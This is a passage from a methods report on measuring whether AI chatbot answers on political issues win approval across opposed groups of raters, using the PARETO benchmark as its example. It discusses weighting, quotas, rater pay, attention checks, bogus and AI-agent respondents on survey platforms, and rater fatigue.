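Weighting also loses precision quickly as the skew grows. In the Prolific sample of Republicans from April 2025, 82% reported having a degree. If the true share were 34%, the weights would be 0.41 for graduates and 3.67 for everyone else, and 100 raters would provide about as much information as 39 unweighted raters. Interlocking quotas avoid this loss, but only if the platform has enough Republicans without degrees. It makes sense to use quotas for the one or two largest skews and weights for the rest, and to publish the effective sample size for each side.

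### The condition for weighting to work

A weighting cell is a group of raters who share a weight, such as the first party's graduates. Weighting removes the bias only if the recruits in each cell rate as the unrecruited people in that cell would. Here, the 40 recruits without degrees must rate the answer as the party's other members without degrees would.

Weighting by education fully corrects a group's score only if the raters at each education level are typical of the members at that level. Suppose 70% of a group's members lack degrees, but only 40 of its 100 raters do. Those 40 may be unusually comfortable with chatbots and rate an answer 0.56 on average, when all members without degrees would average 0.50. If the raters with degrees are typical and average 0.70, the whole group would score the answer 0.56. The unweighted score is 0.644 and the weighted score is 0.602, so weighting removes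 only half of the error.

Weighting can also increase the error. If the 40 recruits are unusually harsh and rate the answer 0.42, the unweighted score is 0.588 and the weighted score is 0.504. The true score is still 0.56, so weighting has doubled the error from 0.028 to 0.056. Too many graduates had pushed the score up while the harsh recruits pulled it down, and weighting corrected only the excess of graduates. Pew Research Center cites two studies of opt-in samples in which demographic weighting often barely reduced the bias and sometimes increased it.

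Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) explain in *Position*, a paper on what AI developers can learn from survey research, that a trait causes bias if it affects both whether people take part and how they rate. Their example is a cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes, and so is more likely to accept a job labeling photos of possible violations and more likely to see a violation in them. Weighting the labelers by age and sex would not reduce this bias unless age or sex were correlated with the annoyance.

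In an approval test, the most worrying trait of this kind is probably a person's attitude to AI. Some evidence from related tasks suggests that attitudes can matter more than demographics. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) tried to predict how individual raters would judge toxic comments. The most useful predictor was whether the rater thought toxic comments were a problem online, followed by the rater's race. Those two facts and the types of social media the rater used predicted ratings about as well as the full set of demographic information. In keynote slides, Eckman (2025) reported early results from a task in which people checked figures that an AI had extracted. People who trusted AI more reported fewer of its errors.

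### Where the targets come from

Weights need population totals for each side, which are much easier to find for some traits than for others. Many surveys report education by party, but for sides based on an issue, the evaluator needs a survey that asked about both education and the issue. PARETO's issue questions closely follow existing polls, so anyone with the respondent-level data from those polls could calculate, for example, how many opponents of school vouchers have degrees.

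No census records how people feel about AI, so an evaluator has to estimate it, for example with a reference survey that asks a small probability sample the same attitude question. Bethlehem warns that the weighted result is only about as precise as this small survey allows, however many people rated the answers. People also answer attitude questions less reliably than factual ones, because some make up their minds on the spot. A question about how often someone uses a chatbot may therefore be better than one about trust, even if trust matters more.

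Eckman and colleagues note that some crowdworkers give false demographic details to protect their privacy, so weights based on those details can also be wrong. If a few graduates in the first party say they have no degree, their ratings get a weight of 1.75 instead of 0.5.

### Raking and multilevel regression

Weighting on several traits at once creates many cells. Two levels of education, four age groups, two sexes and five ethnic groups make 80 cells on each side. PARETO has about 93 readings per side for each kind of answer on each issue, so many cells would be empty or contain only one person.

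Raking avoids the full grid because it needs only the separate totals for each trait. The software adjusts the weights until the education totals are right, then adjusts them for age, which slightly shifts the education totals, then for sex and ethnicity. It repeats the cycle until all the totals fit. Because raking uses only separate totals, it can miss errors in how traits combine. In the example where the graduates came from the wrong parties, the overall totals for party and education were already correct, so raking the whole sample would give everyone a weight of 1 and leave the gap at 0.02. The evaluator has to rake each side separately, against that side's own totals.

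Multilevel regression with poststratification, which statisticians like to call "Mister P," replaces weights with predictions. It has three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts ratings from traits such as side, age and education. Where a group has few raters, the model pulls its estimate toward the average for similar people.
2. Use the model to predict the average rating in every cell, including the empty ones.
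3. Average these predictions, counting each cell in proportion to its share of the population.

If a sample includes only two older women without degrees and both give an answer the top rating, ordinary weighting might use those two ratings to represent millions of people. The model instead treats their high ratings as mostly due to chance.

Statisticians disagree somewhat about how much complex weighting methods help. According to Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018), choosing the right variables matters more than choosing the right method. *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), a reply on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, mostly agrees but argues that complex methods can make a big difference because they let researchers adjust for more variables. Both views suggest that, for an approval test, a simple method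 that includes AI use is likely to work better than an elaborate one that includes only age, sex and race.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is the largest use of the method for AI ratings. The researchers, who work at Prolific, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, with targets for age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant talked with two anonymous models at once and chose the better one. The researchers then adjusted the results to census data.

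Age divided people much more than politics did. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One of Mistral's models came first among Americans under 35 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. A party quota filled with young people could therefore produce the wrong ranking.

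The conversations were mostly about everyday topics such as health, sports and cooking, so politics would probably matter more in a test about abortion. The model adds up separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, so it can't represent an age difference that exists among Republicans but not among Democrats. An evaluator interested in the gap between the two groups most needs to know about such differences. Petrova and colleagues also didn't adjust for education.

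### Correcting ratings that train an AI

Evaluators increasingly want AI graders to replace some human raters, and a grader trained on a skewed pool will learn the skew. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a simple correction in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. PAIR calculates ordinary weights, scales and rounds them to whole numbers, and copies the ratings of underrepresented people until each rating appears in the data as many times as its rounded weight.

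The team simulated raters for 3,000 real tweets. Half of the simulated population was strict, meaning more likely to call a tweet offensive, and half was lenient. A representative dataset had six ratings of each tweet from each type. A skewed one had six from the lenient type and three from the strict type. PAIR duplicated the three strict ratings to restore the balance. The team then trained a language model on each dataset to detect offensive tweets.

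The skewed data worsened the model's calibration, which is how closely its predicted probabilities match the share of people who find a tweet offensive. Calibration got worse as the two types of rater differed more. With PAIR, it was about as good as with representative data. The skew made little difference to a standard measure of accuracy based on yes-or-no predictions, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. An approval score is an average across people, so calibration is more relevant than accuracy for a grader that predicts it.

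The results for hate speech, which was rarer, were unclear across all tweets but more encouraging for the tweets that divided raters most evenly. The larger limitation is that the simulation guarantees the condition for weighting, because there were only two types of rater, the team knew everyone's type, and raters of the same type behaved alike. The experiment shows that copying works if the evaluator has measured the right trait, but it doesn't show how to find that trait.

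Copying ratings also adds no information. The corrected dataset has 12 rows, but by the effective sample size formula, the six lenient and three strict ratings carry about as much information as eight equally weighted ones. An evaluator who calculates the margin of error from the number of rows will make the result look too precise.

### PARETO's quotas and pay

Stray and colleagues set a higher target for conservatives (45%) than for liberals (40%) because their pilot studies had attracted too many liberals. The remaining 15% were moderates. The team first offered everyone $2.25 for a task it expected to take 10 minutes. The liberal and moderate quotas filled within a few days, and the team then relaunched the study for conservatives only, at $3.00.

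The raise increased pay per study by a third, but hourly pay rose by less. The original offer worked out at $13.50 an hour, while the published consent form offers $3.00 for an estimated 12 minutes, or $15 an hour. The raise seems unlikely to have attracted a completely different kind of person, but it may have attracted conservatives who log in less often or are choosier about tasks. They may be more like the conservatives who never join.

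The higher pay could also have skewed the ratings, since some people might rate answers more generously because they feel well paid, and others might join only for the money. Because only conservatives got the raise, any such effect would directly change the gap between the two sides. But the effect would have to be large to change the winning answer on PARETO's averages, which would take a shift of about 0.035. If a third of a side's raters joined late and rated every answer 0.10 higher than they otherwise would have, the side's score would rise by 0.033, just short of that.

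Stray and colleagues don't report separate scores for the conservatives recruited late. Even with those scores, comparing them with the early conservatives would mix the effect of pay with the effect of timing, since the news may have changed between the two waves. A future evaluator could separate these effects by offering the higher rate to a random half of the late recruits. Raising the pay for both sides and leaving a few places open for liberals who join late would be simpler still.

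The finished sample was mostly female and had an average age of 40. Three quarters of the raters were 49 or younger, compared with a little over half of US adults. The sample's racial mix was close to that of the US. About half of the raters worked full time, and 16% were students. The published demographics don't include education.

### How ideology quotas change the sides of an issue

PARETO recruited people by ideology but sorted them into sides by their positions on issues, so its quotas affected the sides only indirectly. Suppose 80% of liberals, 50% of moderates and 20% of conservatives support a policy, and the country is 30% liberal, 35% moderate and 35% conservative. The table compares the policy's supporters in that country with those in a sample that follows PARETO's quotas.

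| | Country | Sample with PARETO's quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters as a share of everyone | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Liberals among supporters | 49% | 66% |
| Moderates among supporters | 36% | 15% |
| Conservatives among supporters | 14% | 19% |

The group of supporters is exactly the right size, but it has fewer than half as many moderates as it should. Opponents of the policy have the same problem, with 15% moderates instead of 34%.

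If moderates rated a balanced answer 0.75 and other supporters rated it 0.65, the average would be 0.69 among supporters in the country but 0.67 among those in the sample. The quotas would make balanced answers look slightly less popular than they are. A platform with too few firm partisans would cause the opposite error, and nobody knows which error is larger.

Weighting can correct the shortage of moderates. In this example, each moderate would count 35/15 = 2.33 times, each liberal 0.75 times and each conservative 0.78 times. The 93 or so readings per side would then be about as informative as 70 unweighted ones. The real weights would depend on the country's mix of ideologies. Pollsters usually find that around a third of Americans call themselves moderate, so PARETO's 15% is almost certainly too low for a representative sample, though it was a reasonable choice for filling both sides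 of 20 issues.

### Evidence that demographics hardly matter

PARETO itself provides the best argument against worrying about any of this. Stray and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted each rating from the kind of answer, the rater's side, the issue, the statement and how politically charged the user's question was. They also included the rater's age, sex, ethnicity, student status and employment status. The coefficients for these five traits were generally small, and almost all were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

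If older people on Prolific were much more generous than younger ones, a regression with 7,434 raters would very likely have detected it. Weighting PARETO to the country's age distribution would therefore probably not change overall approval much.

A demographic trait such as age could affect the gap between the two sides even if its coefficient is about zero, because the regression gives each demographic group one coefficient for both sides. Suppose older conservatives rate answers 0.06 lower than younger conservatives, while older liberals rate them 0.06 higher than younger liberals. If the two sides are equal in size, the coefficient for age will be about zero, but the gap will differ by 0.12 between older and younger raters. A sample with too few older people would then get the gap wrong.

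The same coefficient also covers every kind of answer. Older people could prefer one model and younger people another, as Petrova and colleagues found, without either group giving higher ratings overall. The two studies don't conflict, because one measured how generously people rated overall and the other measured which model they preferred.

The regression didn't include education, AI use or trust in AI, though the written feedback gives a hint about trust. When raters strongly disliked an answer, between 12% and 16% of their comments expressed a general distrust of AI, depending on the kind of answer. These low ratings made up only 8% of the total, so such distrust explains roughly one rating in a hundred. This is reassuring about the people who took part, but much less so about everyone else, since people who distrust AI have an obvious reason to skip a study about chatbots.

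A regression on PARETO's raters cannot show how people outside the pool would rate the answers. An evaluator can at least learn more from the next test by asking raters about their education and chatbot use, which takes a few seconds, and by estimating each trait's effect separately for each side.

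## Screening out careless and fraudulent raters

Weighting raters by age or education works only if they told the truth about themselves, and their ratings are useful only if they read the answers. Some people in opt-in samples do neither. Pollsters use the term "bogus respondents" for people who make no effort to answer truthfully and usually want only the payment. They can click "agree" under four AI answers in a few seconds, and each of those ratings counts as much as a careful one.

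Evaluators look for careless and fraudulent raters using attention checks, which are questions whose correct answers they already know, and other signs such as suspiciously fast answers or nonsense comments. Every check misses some bogus respondents and flags some genuine raters, so screening too little or too much can distort an approval score.

### What bogus respondents do to the scores

According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, bogus respondents tend to give positive answers such as "yes" or "approve." On PARETO's scale, "agree" is worth 0.75. Suppose that 18% of the raters on each side answer carelessly and average 0.75, while the attentive raters average 0.70 on side A and 0.40 on side B. The measured scores are:

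- Side A: 0.82 × 0.70 + 0.18 × 0.75 = 0.709
- Side B: 0.82 × 0.40 + 0.18 × 0.75 = 0.463

If a share c of the raters on each side is careless, and careless raters give the same average approval on both sides, the measured approval gap is (1 − c) times the true gap. When c is about one-sixth, a true gap of 0.30 is measured as about 0.25.

Scores rise most for the answers that a side dislikes. In this example, side B's score rises by 0.06 and side A's by less than 0.01. An answer that a side mildly rejects, with a true score of 0.45, would score 0.50, so disapproval would look like indifference. The ranking of answers within each side stays the same if careless raters treat all answers alike.

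Other raters read carefully but lie about which side they are on, perhaps because the study pays only conservatives. If a share m of the raters on each side are impostors, the measured gap between the two sides' scores is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2m, as with outdated party labels. With m at 10%, true scores of 0.70 and 0.40 become 0.67 and 0.43, and the gap falls from 0.30 to 0.24. If only one side contains impostors, the multiplier is 1 − m and the gap is 0.27.

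If 18% of raters were careless and 10% were counted on the wrong side, a test would show a gap of about 0.20, two thirds of the real one. Both errors make an AI answer look more balanced than it is, so a company that wants a good result has little incentive to look for them.

### The checks and what they catch

An instructed-answer check looks like an ordinary question, such as one about the rater's favorite color, but its text tells the rater which option to choose. This catches people who don't read the question. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey about AI regulation in several countries, used a demanding version that only about 61% of respondents passed. Surely many of those who failed were genuine people reading quickly. When the analysis was restricted to the 8,631 who passed, the results were much the same, with slightly stronger preferences, as one would expect if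 careless answers mostly dilute real ones.

Trap questions ask about something that almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station. They catch people who say "yes" to everything or claim unusual traits to qualify for a study, but they miss people who always answer "no".

Reverse-worded items ask about the same thing from opposite directions. *Surviving the screens* (Blatte and Schaffner, 2026) looked for contradictory answers to such items in the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey conducted by the polling firm YouGov. One pair of items asks whether people support increasing the number of police by 10% and whether they support decreasing it by 10%. Another pair asks about always allowing abortion and about banning it in all circumstances. In 2020 and 2022, 5% or 6% of respondents supported both halves of a given pair, even though YouGov had already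 removed people who rushed, skipped too many questions, repeated one answer too often or typed nonsense.

Someone answering a pair at random can do so in four ways, only one of which supports both halves. Blatte and Schaffner therefore estimate that their two pairs catch between 44% and 75% of inattentive respondents. About 9–10% of the sample contradicted themselves at least once, which would mean that between 12% and 23% were inattentive. Most of them did so on only one pair, though, so many had probably lost concentration for a page rather than for the whole survey. Contradictory pairs suit an approval test because everyone else's answers still give useful information about their politics.

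A minimum completion time screens out people who finish impossibly fast, but it misses anyone who leaves the page open while doing something else. The minimum also has to suit the task. PARETO's raters each read four answers of about 150 words. At 250 words a minute, that takes nearly two and a half minutes, before any ratings or comments, so the team's two-minute minimum for the whole survey was very lenient.

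Requiring a written comment lets the evaluator spot raters who type gibberish or give irrelevant answers, such as "Pizza" to a question about politicians. It may also penalize genuine raters who dislike writing.

Before the survey begins, automated prescreening combines several of these methods with technical signs such as duplicate IP addresses. Identity matching compares a person's name and address with an outside record. It can show that the details belong to a real person, but not that this person is the one answering or is paying attention.

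These checks tend to flag different people. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) found that 126 of 564 workers failed at least one of three checks on honesty, logic and time, but only six failed all three. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) reports only modest correlations among four instructed-answer checks from an earlier experiment, and concludes that people who pass a check may not be representative of attentive people. An evaluator who relies on one check will therefore remove a somewhat arbitrary group of raters.

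### Pew Research Center's comparison of three methods

Pew Research Center's August 2026 study is the most useful recent test of screening. In November 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,114 US adults supplied by CloudResearch from the Lucid marketplace, without demographic quotas. They let everyone finish, then calculated how each of three screening methods would have affected the results.

On the four trap questions, 6% of the full sample said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform the researchers had invented, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which only two were ever built. The researchers flagged the 1,963 people (18%) who said "yes" to at least one question.

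CloudResearch's prescreening system, Sentry, flagged 5,369 people, nearly half the sample. Of these, 70% had written a problematic comment and 47% tended to say "yes," while only 7% failed a check for fraudulent behavior.

The third method matched people to a commercial file of registered voters. Only 49% agreed to give their name and address, and the researchers found a match for 73% of those. The method would therefore have removed 64% of the sample.

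| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Same, ages 18–29 | 10% | 2% or less | 4% | 25% |
| Same, Hispanic | 13% | 2% or less | 3% | 18% |
| Wrote a problematic comment | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Answer-order effect, immigration question | 9 points | 4 points | 5 points | 14 points |
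| Average answer-order effect, 13 questions | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

Many of the 15 questions asked about rare traits, so virtually nobody who answered truthfully would have said "yes" to 10 of them. This behavior almost disappeared after trap questions were used, but that is weaker evidence than the comments and the answer-order effects, because trap questions themselves catch people who say "yes" too often. On those other two measures, trap questions did roughly as well as prescreening while removing far fewer people, but neither method came close to solving the problem.

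Voter-file matching left the sample with worse answers on average than no screening. The people who refused to give their details were better respondents. Only 3% of them said "yes" to at least 10 questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, though possibly someone else. Matching would also suit an approval test poorly because a test of political opinions should probably promise anonymity, as PARETO's consent form did, and an evaluator who has promised not to collect names can't match them.

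### Carelessness in the question that sorts raters

Answer order matters a lot in an approval test, because the test may use a single question to assign a rater to a side. The immigration question in the table offered two positions, much like PARETO's issue questions. When the option of not letting undocumented immigrants stay legally came first, 43% chose it, compared with 34% when it came second.

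The simplest explanation is that 9% of people picked whichever option came first, while 34% really opposed legal status and 57% really supported it. If an evaluator shuffles the order, half of the first-option pickers land on each side, where they make up 12% of the smaller side (4.5 / 38.5) and 7% of the larger one (4.5 / 61.5). If the restrictive option always comes first, they make up 21% of the restrictive side (9 / 43) and none of the other.

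Suppose attentive raters on both sides give an answer 0.60, and raters who always pick the first option give it 0.75. If the question that sorts raters into sides lists its options in a fixed order, the side listed first scores the answer about 0.63 and the other side 0.60. That order causes the entire 0.03 gap. Shuffling the options is free and reduces the false gap to less than 0.01.

When researchers sort raters by how they say they voted, screening out bogus respondents can make the vote estimate less accurate. Before screening, 48% of Pew Research Center's sample reported voting for Donald Trump and 48% for Kamala Harris, which underestimated Trump's share by two points. Every screening method moved the estimate toward Harris and away from the actual result. Genuine respondents in the sample leaned too far toward Harris, and bogus respondents had partly offset that error by claiming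 to have voted for Trump.

Bogus respondents seem to name whoever won an election, rather than favoring Republicans in particular. In an earlier study by the same organization, people who said "yes" to at least 10 questions favored Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points when asked about the 2020 election. Removing bogus respondents also raised reported turnout among self-described registered voters from 84% to 87%, further from a better estimate of 77%. This was probably because the answer for having voted came last in the list, and the people removed tended to pick answers from the top.

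In the 2024 sample, people who wrote problematic comments favored Trump by 29 points. If 12% of voters wrote such comments, they would make up roughly 16% of the self-described Trump voters and 8% of the Harris voters. Suppose an evaluator treated Trump and Harris voters as the opposed sides, and the genuine raters among them gave an answer 0.60 and 0.72 respectively, the scores of GPT's default in PARETO. If the bogus respondents on both sides averaged 0.75, the gap between the sides would shrink from 0.12 to about 0.10. The gap could also change after the next election without any change in the AI, because the bogus respondents might move to the other side.

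### False identities

Trap questions and prescreening flagged people aged 18 to 29 and Hispanic people especially often. Trap questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic at a rate 22 percentage points higher than non-Hispanic White people, and prescreening flagged them at a rate 19 points higher. Both methods also flagged men more often than women, by nine points with trap questions and six with prescreening.

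Pew Research Center warns against concluding that young or Hispanic people are poor survey-takers. Many of the flagged people probably lied about belonging to these groups. Researchers often look for young and Hispanic respondents, so claiming to be young or Hispanic improves the chance of qualifying for a survey. Surveys also tend to ask about Hispanic ethnicity with a yes-or-no question, so someone who answers "yes" to everything is recorded as Hispanic.

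Voter-file matching gives some support to this explanation. It removed Hispanic people at the same rate as non-Hispanic Black people, and at a rate only six points higher than non-Hispanic White people. Matching mostly removes people for harmless reasons, such as privacy or not being registered, so it doesn't single out the groups that bogus respondents tend to say they belong to.

False identities are particularly harmful when the group is small, because a few false claims can make up much of it. Of the 60,000 respondents in the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, 839 identified as transgender, and 240 of these contradicted themselves on police or abortion. When Blatte and Schaffner left out those 240, Biden's lead over Trump among voters in the group rose from 59 to 69 points. Among Hispanic respondents, a larger group, leaving out those who contradicted themselves raised Trump's share by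 only 1.8 points.

Weighting can give careless and fraudulent raters even more influence. In the 2020 survey, people who contradicted themselves on both pairs had an average weight of 1.38, compared with 0.98 for people who never did, because they claimed to belong to groups that the sample lacked. If an evaluator has too few young conservatives and counts each one twice, some of the people counted twice may be neither young nor conservative. It makes sense to screen raters before weighting and to look at how many people in each heavily weighted group failed a check.

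### Removing genuine raters

Groups can fail checks at different rates for reasons other than lying. Blatte and Schaffner review research showing that young, Black, male and less educated respondents fail attention checks more often, though later work complicates this. In one study on climate change, nearly 58% of respondents failed an instructed-answer check, and they differed from the main sample in education and on five attitudes. A check that removes more than half of a sample is in effect a recruitment rule.

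*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), which compared people with AI models, used no attention checks. It cites evidence that screening with these checks leaves young and less educated people underrepresented, and that some participants deliberately disobey the checks because they find them controlling. Leaving them out seems too cautious for a paid opt-in sample, but the checks do risk skewing who remains in it.

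Suppose half of a side's members have degrees. Graduates rate an answer 0.70 and non-graduates rate it 0.50, so the side's true score is 0.60. An evaluator recruits 50 genuine raters from each group and uses a demanding check that removes 20% of the graduates and 50% of the non-graduates. The remaining 40 graduates and 25 non-graduates average (40 × 0.70 + 25 × 0.50) / 65 = 0.62. If the check doesn't change the other side's average, the approval gap is off by 0.02.

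Weighting by education would correct the bias in this example, but not in cases like the climate study, where the people who failed had different attitudes from those who passed. Losing more people from one side than the other is less serious in itself, because each side's average is calculated separately.

Trap questions also flag education groups at different rates. In the Pew Research Center study, the rate for people with some college education was 11 percentage points lower than for college graduates and seven points lower than for people with no more than a high school education. Graduates seem unlikely to misunderstand a question about the space station more often than others, so false claims about education may partly explain the difference. With prescreening, by contrast, the rate for the least educated group was 13 points higher than for graduates. An evaluator who switches methods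 could therefore change the education mix of both sides.

Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023), in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, tested checks in several online samples and found that performance on them was modestly associated with age and race, but not consistently with party, ideology or interest in politics. Checks like theirs are therefore unlikely to remove many more conservatives than liberals, though they could still remove some kinds of conservatives more than others.

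Making careless raters pay attention would be better than removing them. In 2021, Blatte and Schaffner pointed out the contradiction to a random half of the people who had contradicted themselves on police spending and asked whether they had meant it; 53% said yes. The warned group didn't slow down afterward, and 33% contradicted themselves again, this time on abortion, compared with 35% of those who had received no warning. Other researchers have had some success with warnings at the start of a survey, so an early request to read carefully is worth trying, but an evaluator shouldn't rely on it.

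### Exclusions after a rater has read an answer

The timing of a check matters as much as its difficulty. When an evaluator randomly assigns answers to raters, the groups who see different answers differ only by chance. A check given after raters see an answer can exclude people because of how they reacted to it, and the remaining groups are then no longer comparable.

Suppose 100 raters from one side read an answer that argues against them. Eighty finish it and rate it 0.40. The other 20 get annoyed, stop reading, rate it 0.10 and fail a question about its content. The average across all 100 is 0.34. Another 100 raters from the same side read a balanced answer, and all of them finish it and answer the content question correctly. Eighty rate it 0.70 and the 20 who are easily annoyed rate it 0.50, for an average of 0.66.

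The true difference between the two answers is 0.32. If the evaluator removes everyone who failed the question, the first answer's score rises to 0.40 and the difference shrinks to 0.26, because the strongest objectors are removed from the first answer's average but kept in the second's. Removing raters for rude one-word comments or very short reading times can have the same effect, because both may reflect a real opinion about the answer.

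Kane and colleagues recommend measuring attention before the experiment instead. Everyone reads the same passage on a dull subject, such as scientific publishing or stadium licenses, then answers a factual question about it on the next screen and can't go back to check. The passages average about 140 words, almost the length of a PARETO answer, so they test the kind of reading the raters will have to do. In replications of published experiments, effects were larger among people who answered correctly, and adding the passage didn't noticeably change the overall results.

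An evaluator who removes raters on this basis may still end up with too few people with less education, but the loss affects every answer equally, so the comparison between answers remains fair. The two early checks in the nine-source comparison had the same advantage. A check at the start adds a little reading and can't detect a rater who loses interest during a long task.

Later evidence is still useful for diagnosis. The evaluator can publish each side's scores with and without the people who failed, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence* did for its full sample and those who passed. If the gap between the sides barely changes, there is no need to argue about the threshold, but if it changes a lot, readers should know that the result depends on the threshold.

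### PARETO's exclusions

Stray and colleagues at Berkeley screened raters using reading times, comments, and Prolific's automated checks for bots and AI-written text. They removed only 51 of 7,485 people, or 0.7%. The minimum reading time removed nobody, because Prolific already rejects people who finish too fast.

The team looked for people who hadn't submitted exactly four comments and for people who had pasted the same comment more than once. It removed those who repeated a comment if they had also done badly on one of Prolific's checks, or if the comment was nonsense or plainly about another topic. The team then used GPT-5.4-mini to search all the comments for nonsense, irrelevance and details that might identify someone, and checked the results by hand.

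Excluding raters on this evidence could bias comparisons, because all of it comes from after they had read the answers, but 51 people are too few to make much difference. Even if all 51 belonged to one side (about 3,700 people if the sides are equal in size) and would have given every answer the lowest rating, including them would have lowered that side's average scores by only about 0.01.

The raters who passed the checks matter more than those who were removed. The published checks include no trap questions, so a careless rater who typed four plausible comments would remain. This would be alarming on Lucid, where 18% of people failed trap questions, but Prolific's raters are much more careful. If 5% of PARETO's raters on each side were careless, the true gap for GPT's default would be 0.126 instead of the measured 0.12, and at 18% it would be 0.146. Carelessness of this kind makes PARETO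 underestimate how far GPT's default leans liberal, so it is not a good reason to doubt that it leans that way.

PARETO's most questionable choice is the statement "This AI response is biased against my view." PARETO uses it as one of the seven ratings, with the scale reversed, but also describes it as an attention check. These uses conflict because raters who approve of an answer and also call it biased may not be careless. They may be clicking "agree" without reading, or they may have read an argument against their own position, noticed that it was one-sided, and approved of it anyway because it was clear and honest. An approval test should keep the ratings of people who did the latter.

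The statement also had the weakest correlations with the others, which the team attributes to the extra mental effort that reversed statements require. A tired but honest rater could easily misread it. The team's account of the 51 removals doesn't mention this statement as a reason, so the problem may not have affected the scores. Anyone who reuses the benchmark shouldn't remove raters for a single mismatch.

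A reversed statement is more useful for correcting a tendency to agree. A rater who clicks "agree" on all five statements about an answer scores 0.75 on "I approve of this AI response." The average of all five, with the bias statement reverse-scored, is (4 × 0.75 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.65. With equal numbers of normal and reversed statements, the same rater would score 0.50 and no longer inflate approval, but would still shrink the gap.

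PARETO's data also allow a stricter test of attention. A rater who chose "strongly agree" for all seven statements on all four answers almost certainly wasn't reading. Choosing "neither agree nor disagree" every time is weaker evidence of carelessness, because someone without an opinion can consistently choose it for a statement and its reverse. Recalculating the main scores without the raters who always chose "strongly agree" would be quick.

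### AI-written responses

Until recently, evaluators could treat a coherent, careful response as a sign of a careful person. A 2025 study by Sean Westwood showed that AI chatbots could infiltrate online surveys. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, concludes that AI agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks. Attention checks can still catch careless people, but passing one no longer shows that a rater is human.

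How often AI agents actually take surveys is less clear. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, the comparison of ten platforms by Gordon and colleagues, detected automated respondents in 11–16% of submissions on MTurk and in 1% or less everywhere else. Most of the detected responses looked like they came from older, scripted bots. Gordon told Retraction Watch that these responses were low in consistency, comprehension and honesty, whereas AI chatbots taking the same survey had done better than people on nearly every measure.

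Prolific paid for that study and made its detection tool. In a trial, the tool identified all 125 surveys that AI had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. Westwood, who had declined to collaborate, objected that outside researchers couldn't check the claims because Prolific hadn't given them access to the tool.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports a more worrying range, with 6% to 41% of participants failing its AI tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. Of the verified humans who took the tests in person under supervision, 2.4% also failed. If the tests caught every AI agent and humans online fail as often as those tested in person, the 6% failure rate on the best platform suggests that about 4% of its participants were AI agents. The two studies used different tests, so they may disagree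 partly because they counted different things as AI agents. Both found large differences between platforms.

Failing an attention check doesn't prove that a respondent is a bot, because bored people fail them too. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Sulik criticizes a study of raw MTurk data for assuming otherwise.

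People who use AI to help with their answers are a separate and probably larger group. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third said they had used AI models in some of their survey work. About a quarter sometimes used them for help with writing, and fewer than 10% used them very often. These figures cover any past survey, so the share using AI in a given study should be lower. *A Penny for Your Prompts* reports suspected AI use in 8% of one Prolific group and in none of another group of 50, whom the researchers had asked not to use it. The groups are too small to show that asking works, but the request adds only one sentence to the instructions.

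An approval test needs to distinguish raters who use AI to write their comments from those who use it to choose their ratings. Raters who judge an answer honestly and then ask a chatbot to tidy up their comments have still given genuine ratings. Removing them could exclude people who find writing difficult, and so skew the sample by education or language. For this reason, PARETO's rule of combining a failed check with repeated comments was sensible. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports a false-positive rate of 0.6% for its test of AI-written text. At that rate, the test would wrongly flag about 45 of 7,434 honest raters, nearly as many people as the team removed in total.

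If AI chooses the ratings, the test measures how a model rates AI answers rather than how people do. According to the 2026 review, even modest contamination can shift estimates of public opinion and make extreme attitudes look rarer. People who strongly object to seeing the other side's case would then seem less common than they are, and balanced answers would look safer. Suppose people rate a balanced answer 0.65 and AI agents rate it 0.90. If 1% of the raters on each side are agents, the answer's score rises by less than 0.003. At 16%, the upper figure for MTurk, it rises by 0.04 on both sides, and any gap between the sides shrinks slightly.

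Checks alone are unlikely to keep out AI-generated answers, because detection tools and AI agents will both keep changing. The review considers settings less vulnerable when participants are supervised or their identities have been verified. How much a person could earn by cheating also depends on the platform. Pew Research Center calculates that a member of its own probability panel could earn about $22 a month by letting AI answer, since each person has one account and receives fewer than two surveys a month. On an opt-in platform, the same person could try to open several accounts and take surveys all day.

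## Limiting rater fatigue

A rater who passes every attention check at the start of a session may read the last AI answer less carefully than the first. Fatigue here means declining effort during a session, whether the rater is tired, bored or hurrying to get paid. Like other careless answering, it usually makes opposed sides look more alike.

### How effort falls during a task

Survey researchers use the term "satisficing" for giving an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. In an approval test, some raters satisfice by skimming. PARETO's balanced answers gave each side's case its own paragraph, so a rater who stopped halfway would have read only one side's case. The team varied which case came first, so skimming shouldn't favor either side on average, but skimmers would still be rating a one-sided text.

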